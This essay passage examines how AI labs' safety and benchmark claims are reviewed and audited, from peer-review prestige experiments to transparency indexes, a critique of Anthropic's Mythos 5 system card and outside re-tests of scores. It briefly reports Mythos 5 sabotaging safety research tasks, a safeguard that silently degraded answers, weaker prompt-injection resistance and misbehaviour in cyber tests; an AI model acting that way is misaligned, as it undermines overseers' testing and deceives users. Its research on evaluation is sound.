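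*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) largely avoided this problem by varying the name shown on a single finance manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, who was then little known. The team invited some 3,300 researchers to review it for a journal. According to a summary in *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no one, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The team then randomly assigned one of the three versions of the manuscript to people who had agreed without seeing a name, so that eagerness to review would not affect the verdicts.

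| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% |

The text was identical, so the names account for the difference. The effect was very large, although the study used a single manuscript in a field where judgements of quality may be especially subjective, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Huber and colleagues concluded that hiding names is a minimum requirement for unbiased review.

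Other studies mostly find effects in the same direction, but smaller or less consistent ones. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021), which covers 5,027 submissions, found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after ICLR began hiding names in 2018, though other things may also have changed between those years. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, by Tim Pleskac and three colleagues, compared reviews of 530 conference submissions with and without names. Named review favoured senior co-authors, but the two methods agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviews are so noisy. An older experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, covered 1,498 papers and found no significant effect for authors at the very best universities. The main finding of *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the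 peer review of abstracts* is in its title. The effect of prestige probably depends on how famous the name is and how much other information the reviewer has.

If a laureate's papers are usually sound, the laureate's name is evidence that the one under review is sound too, and Goldman's novice would be right to use it. But people go wrong when they treat a review influenced by that name as a separate check. Someone who trusts a lab because of its reputation, and then trusts its report more because an expert who admires the lab praised it, has counted the same reputation twice. Conferences can reduce this risk by removing names from papers. This would hardly work for a system card, because describing the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra reveals who built it.

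### How people judge preprints

Researchers say that names matter less to them than these experiments suggest. Courtney Soderberg, Timothy Errington and Brian Nosek surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines about what makes a preprint credible, and published the results in 2020. Respondents gave most weight to open data and materials and to signs that someone had independently verified the claims, and less to information about the authors. The survey measured what researchers think should persuade them, not what does, and Huber's reviewers might well have given the same answers.

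Lab reports should rate poorly by the respondents' own standards. A typical system card doesn't include the data, code or model a reader would need to check its claims, and its author is among the first things a reader sees.

Preprints also make it harder to hide authors' names during formal review. In a 2022 study of two computer science conferences from 2021, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that more than a third of reviewers admitted searching online for a paper they had been assigned. A famous lab's preprint is easy to find, so its authors may keep some advantage even when a conference removes their names.

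People outside science often don't distinguish preprints from peer-reviewed papers. Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle ran five studies in Germany and the United States, published in 2022. Participants found results from preprints as credible as results from peer-reviewed articles until they read a short explanation of peer review, and then they trusted the preprints less. The studies used findings in psychology, and an official who reads AI reports for a living may already know the difference. Still, the results suggest a simple improvement: stating beside a claim that no independent specialist has reviewed it. The international safety assessment partly does this with its asterisks.

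### Too many papers

The NeurIPS experiments measured refereeing before AI could write a plausible paper in an afternoon. ICLR received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from a leading conference on theoretical computer science. At three reviews each, the latest batch would need 180,000 reviews. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an association for AI research, received nearly 29,000 papers and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, as Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

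Some authors seem not to have read their own submissions. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and ten on arXiv that contain made-up or missing results, or notes about them. One states that all its values are "simulated placeholder results" that somebody should replace with real ones. Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon, cautions that such notes don't prove that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive. The thirty papers are a tiny fraction of all submissions to ICLR and arXiv, but the 20 sent to ICLR show that the prospect of peer review doesn't always make authors check their work.

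Shah is also an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. An editor there invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers, according to the journal's blog. Three months before that post, the journal had announced a yearly limit on submissions per author.

Reviewers use AI too, sometimes against the rules. At ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference between the groups in scores or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted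 using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. Because many reviewers in both groups broke the rules, the trial measured the effect of the policies more than the effect of AI.

AI reviews may already be better than human ones. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the two researchers could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, while editors of a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that these tools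 can be tricked, which matters more when authors have a strong incentive to trick them.

Conferences and journals are adopting AI reviews alongside human ones. AAAI added one to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026, and AISTATS plans to release an AI review with the human ones, according to its *Call for Papers* for 2027. This weakens the labs' best excuse for skipping review. If an AI can produce a competent review within hours, a lab could get one before launch and publish it with the system card. But an AI reviewer can't examine data that the lab withholds any better than a human can, and a lab that used its own model would still be assessing its own work.

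### STOC's new rules

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, has changed its rules more radically than most conferences. Its committee worries that AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names, agree to have their papers made public, and disclose substantial use of AI. Reviewers may also use AI but remain responsible for their judgements.

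Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* describe the video as supplementary material that reviewers don't have to watch, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This rule makes more sense if the conference wants speakers who can answer questions than if its aim is to find true theorems.

STOC considers this an experiment. The limit on submissions did not keep the numbers down. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 papers, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, but STOC's public list has 1,665.

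The decision to show names conflicts with the evidence on prestige. The committee argues that authors should take responsibility for their work and that names make it easier to avoid conflicts of interest. It has accepted a greater risk of favouritism to make people accountable. A lab report such as the Astra card has the drawbacks of both systems, because it shows the company's name but no individual author has to answer for a particular test.

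### A proposal for safety claims

In May 2026, four computer scientists at Oxford proposed a rule to address unverifiable safety claims. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the field suffers from an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, they say, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important. A paper on image recognition typically comes with code and a fixed test set, but a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may come with only a paragraph of prose.

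Vishwarupe and colleagues support this with a table that rates five kinds of claim by consequence and reproducibility. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, and probably overstate how often readers can reproduce ordinary machine learning results. It is still hard to deny that more consequential claims tend to be harder to reproduce, though this is partly because they often concern dangerous capabilities, and a full account of those tests could help an attacker. For example, OpenAI's evidence that Astra falls short of its Critical level in biology relies on unpublished laboratory data and thresholds that OpenAI set itself.

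The proposal covers claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. It covers a test score only if the authors use it to argue for such a conclusion. A model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, or 10²⁶, the one in California's law. The proposal also covers papers that test smaller models for certain dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous hacking or strategic deception. Authors would list every safety claim, describe exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to one of three tiers.

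| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Release adds no material risk | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | Full empirical support |
| 2. Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
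| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why not | Context only |

The third tier, the most original part, covers authors who can't show their evidence to anyone. They could still mention a result, but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the tiers with an invented model, Frontier-7B. Its refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts rises from 71% to 94%, which is a Tier 1 claim. The claim that it stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts is Tier 2, so a confidential panel would see the prompts and the scoring. The claim that 90 days of use brought no apparent rise in incidents is Tier 3, so the authors could offer it only as background.

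The scheme would begin with five extra questions on the form that NeurIPS authors already complete. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government AI safety institutes would test confidential review on at most five papers. From the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how much outsiders could verify, and authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith could have their papers rejected without review.

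### Objections to the Oxford plan

The most obvious objection is that secrecy rules out review. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the second and third tiers don't require publication, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine material that the public can't see. This is a good answer. Ordinary readers still couldn't check a lab's claim themselves, but they would be relying on people who had examined the evidence and had less to gain than the lab from a favourable verdict.

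The panel could also leak secrets or come under the labs' influence. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude lab employees, record who opened which files and bar anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years. That last rule might leave few qualified people, because AI safety is a small and closely connected field. The panel would presumably know which lab it was judging, so prestige could still affect its judgment. In the 2021 experiment, some committees missed flaws that other committees thought fatal, so one confidential panel's approval would not be conclusive.

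Another objection is that labs test models under artificial conditions, so even a reproducible result may not hold once customers use the model. The proposal addresses this by requiring authors to state those conditions and limit their conclusions accordingly. Reproducing a test wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but it would help others find its source.

The paper answers five objections, but not that review is too slow, which may be the objection labs care about most. NeurIPS took four months to review papers in 2021, and a government that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous needs an answer sooner. The pilot's limit of five papers would also leave most frontier models unreviewed. A standing panel could work faster, but it would resemble an inspectorate more than a conference.

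Labs could also publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company website doesn't. But the methods they list as published "at or around NeurIPS" include Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, which is a preprint. DeepSeek put its R1 report through review at *Nature*, which shows that some labs value the approval, though that review came after the model's release.

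They add that readers learn something when a lab won't show its evidence even in confidence. That would be true only if the lab had to choose in public between showing the evidence and dropping the claim, and a lab that never submits its system card to NeurIPS never faces that choice. The new paperwork would fall mainly on people who already submit to peer review, including university researchers who test for dangerous capabilities. The rule could discourage some of them, while a lab could still announce on release day that its model was below the threshold.

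## What the reports disclose and what they leave out

Referees seldom review lab reports, but several research groups have audited them after publication. The auditors read the reports without testing the models, so they can tell whether a lab has given readers enough information to judge a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the best-known audit, checked 13 companies against 100 indicators and gave a point for each one a company satisfied. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote reports for the audit, and the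 Index team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources.

The companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, and none of them trains models at the frontier. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other large developers averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

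The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the latest fall is probably smaller than it looks. The team rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several stricter. It also added four companies, including the two that came last. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, which stricter indicators alone could explain. Mistral lost 37, but it had written its own report in 2024 and not in 2025. Meta's loss of 29 points is harder to explain this way, because it submitted a report both years. OpenAI, which also submitted a report both years, lost 14.

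Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models. They published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Readers therefore can't tell how much this overlap has inflated the scores.

Wan and colleagues later published the index in a refereed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so it has been peer reviewed, unlike most of the documents it covers. The December 2025 edition is still the latest. It took a year to produce, and its OpenAI entry was o3, a model from April 2025. By December OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

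Free Systems' *Model Cards* keeps up better because it is less ambitious. It turns the labs' documents into 28 trading cards, one per model, so people can compare test scores and safety evidence and look for gaps. The set covers nine labs and runs from o3 to models released in September 2026. Seven of the cards are for Anthropic models from one six-month period, which suggests how much an auditor would have to read. The set includes nine OpenAI models but only two from Google DeepMind, so it is too uneven to rank the labs.

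### Missing details about the tests

A test score depends heavily on how the tester ran the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, such as the prompt format or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. The paper drew on databases, which may have omitted some details given in the original documents.

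Academic papers are not much better at disclosing how they tested a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems. Among those whose model had a reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the mode was on. Sending system cards to academic referees might therefore do little to fix such omissions unless the referees had a checklist.

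*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and the labs. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance, its construction and grading, the effort made to draw out the model's ability, the results, the comparison with humans and the conclusions. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the lab can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

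Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the checklist, then applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They scored most tests separately before comparing results, and invited the companies to object. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, but no single test came close to that number. Google DeepMind's best-documented test at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23.

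Two of their examples show how much an omission can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's creators later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the rest. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison isn't exact.

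None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The labs gave no sample questions, did not fully describe how they had prompted the models, and did not say what results would have changed their conclusion about the danger. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports from that spring were probably worse. The researchers' overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

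### Who tested, and what they tested for

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of testing. Each of nine features received 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the testers had examined (1.25), and lowest for the testers' access and resources (0.35) and "integrity" (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and who paid them.

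Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, at 1.44, though another Google document scored 0.56. Mistral's report and the original report on DeepSeek-R1, which *Nature* had not yet refereed, both scored lowest, at 0.22.

Outside evaluators wrote seven of the 20 reports. Those seven averaged 0.98, only slightly better than the developers' 0.80, and all of them scored zero on integrity. Readers trust outside evaluators largely because they are supposed to be independent, yet none of the seven reports disclosed how the evaluators got the work or who paid for it.

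Labs are also uneven in what they test for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It examined coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

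Part of that gap comes from the method, because the team found outsiders' papers by searching for each of the seven subjects but included developers' reports whatever they were about. The decline in developers' reporting doesn't depend on this comparison and is more worrying. Outsiders can measure bias in a released model, but they can't find out what the lab paid its data workers. Developers told the interviewers that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

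Regulators may not make the information public either. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly call for private disclosure, as the EU's documentation form does.

### Simula's reading of an Anthropic card

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block risky requests in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both in more than 300 pages. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared this card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

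According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or private scoring methods, others on large amounts of computing power or on settings that customers can't use. For example, Anthropic admitted in the card's revision log on 25 June that the published scores for its in-house version of BenchCAD, an image benchmark, did not use a grading change the card had described. An outsider could hardly have caught this error. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that testers without an invitation could not check Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic never released it to the public.

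Simula's more serious charge is that Anthropic reported worsening safety results quietly, under a reassuring headline. It gives three examples:

- The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it.
- The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.
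- The model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

The charge is strongest for the institute's finding. Anthropic's executive summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and better aligned than other developers' models, but omits the sevenfold increase. In its launch post, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour "low". However, Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 7% would be less serious than a rise from 10% to 70%.

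The self-harm example is weaker because Anthropic mentions those regressions and a partial fix in the executive summary. On prompt injection, the summary reports the best result yet on one outside benchmark, and coding and computer-use scores between those of two earlier models. Mythos 5 is therefore better or worse at resisting these attacks depending on the test and the older model used for comparison.

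Simula also criticised a safeguard that made Fable 5 perform worse on advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic had built it to hinder people using the model to develop rival frontier models. By 11 June, two days after publishing the card, the company had replaced it with one that sends such requests to an Opus model and, in its apps, notifies the user. Simula's summary appeared later that month, while both models were offline under a US government order, but it doesn't mention the change.

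Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and how its models compared with competitors', though it had stopped giving some details about contaminated training data. Simula saw similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern industry-wide. Anthropic has made no known public reply.

### One claim about biological weapons

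The card's most consequential claim is probably that Mythos 5 does not reach "CB-2", Anthropic's threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concedes that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The table lists what a reader would need in order to check the claim, and what the card's section on biological risk provides.

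| What a reader needs | Given | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Final Mythos 5 for the automated CB-2 tests and a planning exercise; an earlier version without refusal training for expert attacks and uplift trials | A direct comparison of the two versions |
| Task set | An outline of each task and the number of teams | Sample sequences from the automated tests |
| Effort to draw out ability | Time, hardware and text limits; eight attempts per condition | The exact prompts |
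| Human comparison | 57 specialists on one automated test | Any human score on the other; teams working without the model in the planning exercise |
| Pass mark | A mark for each automated test | A rule for turning the results into a verdict |
| Who ran it | Anthropic ran most tests; the biotech firm Dyno Therapeutics supplied and scored two; outside experts graded the plans | The graders' names and pay, and whether they disagreed |

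This is much more than Reed and colleagues found in the reports from spring 2025. Some of the gaps are defensible. Dyno, for example, keeps its sequences unpublished so that no model can have trained on them. It matters more that Anthropic tested an earlier version of its model than the one it released. Anthropic expects the two versions to have similar abilities, which is plausible, but it did not check. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

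The missing rule is the biggest gap. In one of Dyno's tests, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic's two marks for this test were beating 75% of the human specialists and beating the best of them. On average, Mythos 5 passed the lower mark for both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any human had.

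In Dyno's other test, the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. The pass mark was the performance of ESM-2, an existing protein model. Mythos 5 passed, as did every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards, so passing no longer distinguishes a worrying model from its predecessors.

Mythos 5 passed a stated mark on both tests, but Anthropic still placed it below the CB-2 threshold. This is consistent because the company regards these skills as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. The card doesn't specify what combination of results would have been sufficient.

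Anthropic considers the planning exercise its strongest piece of evidence that the model had reached CB-2. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered rice fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

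That is weak evidence, because there were only six teams. If both kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and they could easily do so even if the specialists kept a modest advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the specialists would have compared without it.

On the other side, Anthropic relies mainly on two weaknesses that experts noticed while working with the model. The model rarely produced ideas they considered new, and it showed poor judgement, for instance by carrying out plans after spotting their flaws. These are sensible reasons and bear directly on whether a model can replace a leading scientist, but readers have only Anthropic's summary of what the experts saw. Anthropic adds that it could not test the designs in a laboratory, and that better prompting would probably fix some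 of the model's other faults.

A reader can see that the decision was close but can't confirm or overturn it. A referee might have accepted the decision and still asked Anthropic to state what result would change it next time. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new safeguards for advanced biology anyway, so it did not rely on the decision alone.

### What an audit of documents can miss

McCaslin and colleagues built STREAM to rate reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a lab could satisfy every criterion with a test so easy to pass, or so remote from real weapons work, that its result meant very little. Similarly, under the scoring used by Staufer and colleagues, a lab that openly justified having no review process would get full marks for that item.

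Scores also partly reflect how much effort a company puts into reporting. In the transparency index, companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to prepare them.

Disclosing more can also expose a lab to more criticism. Simula could criticise the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had printed the British institute's finding. If a rival never invited the institute in, or left out its result, a critic reading the rival's card would have no such finding to object to. The transparency index addresses this by giving no points for undisclosed information, which is one reason xAI scored so badly. But it gives the same credit for disclosing an alarming result as a comforting one, so its scores don't show which model is more dangerous. Auditors treat labs more fairly when they ask every lab the same question and report each failure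 to answer than when they search the longest card for bad news.

The audits also agree partly because they share authors. Anka Reuel of Stanford worked on the audit card study, the social impact study and *Evaluation Cards*. Michael Riegler, who led Simula's analysis, also worked on the social impact study and *Evaluation Cards*. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and STREAM. Their agreement that labs omit too much is still persuasive, because anyone can check the documents, but there are fewer independent opinions behind it than there are papers.

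Even a perfect audit of a report would be limited to what the lab knew when it wrote the report. The executive summary of Anthropic's June card first rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions as "low". On 25 June the company corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the card. In the card for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low", citing newly disclosed incidents, absent from the June card, in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

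## What happened when outsiders re-tested lab claims

Checking a system card's scores requires running the tests again, which outsiders seldom do. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs they collected. The few re-tests are the closest thing readers have to the track record that Goldman's novice would want.

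### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam was probably the best-known number in its 2023 report. Martínez (2024) tried to trace the figure's source in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. OpenAI attributed its percentiles to official score distributions, but none of the references it listed covered this exam, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles.

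Outside collaborators tested GPT-4 on the bar exam for OpenAI and gave it 298 points out of 400. In a footnote to an early draft of their own paper, they put the score near the 90th percentile on a chart "generally available online". The best-known charts come from Illinois. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. On the latest July chart Martínez could find, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

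Martínez then compared GPT-4 with people taking the exam for the first time, assuming their scores follow a normal distribution. The percentile of a score x is Φ((x − μ)/σ), where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, so GPT-4's 158 put it at the 79th percentile, but it did much worse on the essays.

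| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

Comparing the score only with those of people who passed is harsh, since it leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's claim was about test takers, so the first two rows are the fairer correction. Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half and got the same score as OpenAI's collaborators, but he found problems with how they had graded the essays. The score therefore partly held up, and the main error was the choice of comparison group. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

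### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which created the test, ran the released version of o3 the following April and measured about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025). OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model with far more computing time, and Epoch AI used a newer edition of the problem set. Both scores could be accurate, but customers who bought o3 because of the December result got a weaker model than the one OpenAI had tested.

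Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Readers of the December score did not know that OpenAI had the answers to most of the benchmark, though this doesn't show that it trained o3 on them.

The test itself had serious faults. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI now puts the error rate in the original main set at 43%, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57%. If that rate also applied to the problems OpenAI used, o3's 25% would correspond to about 44% of the sound problems, and Epoch AI's 10% to about 18%. Keeping test problems secret protects against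 contamination but leaves few people able to find errors in them.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

LMArena ranks models by having visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of the model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. When LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the model fell to fifth.

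LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Maverick model to appeal to voters (Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, changed its rules and tested the downloadable version. That version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In Meta's defence, LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. Meta denied inflating its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

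### Why honest scores differ

Testers can get very different scores from the same model if they count attempts differently. In spring 2026 the UK's AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate p is 30%, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

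1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 16 | 99.7% |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of about fifteen cybersecurity tests. Most count a single attempt, but Anthropic allowed eight on a test of attacks on blockchain contracts. OpenAI used a 12-attempt measure for its hacking challenges and a 16-attempt one for its simulated networks.

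A reader can't simply convert an overall benchmark score from one scoring rule to another. Two models could both score 30% with one attempt per task. If the first has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, allowing four attempts raises its score to 76%. If the second always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others, its score stays at 30%.

Chance also matters more than most score tables suggest. On a test with n questions, the standard error of a score p is

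√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 60% on 50 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. A tester using Epoch AI's 50 held-back FrontierMath questions could therefore detect a large advantage from seeing the answers to the other questions, but would probably miss a small one.

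The formula measures how much luck in the choice of questions affects a score. Two testers who use the same questions share that luck, so their scores should be closer together, though a model's answers also vary between runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

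The software around a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Epoch AI found that changing the tools and instructions used on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer service test differed by 23 points depending on how the tester connected to the model.

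Labs don't always run the same questions. OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems and averaged over four trials, while Google apparently used all 500 and averaged over ten, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. Omitting 23 problems has a limited effect, since a score of 70% on 477 problems could become between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set.

Computing budgets can matter more. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task on its shorter tests, but it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer measure how long a task they can handle. On the simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do even better with more.

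One model name can cover several versions. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for its predecessor. That difference by itself is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would split nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second network that no model had finished before, which is better evidence.

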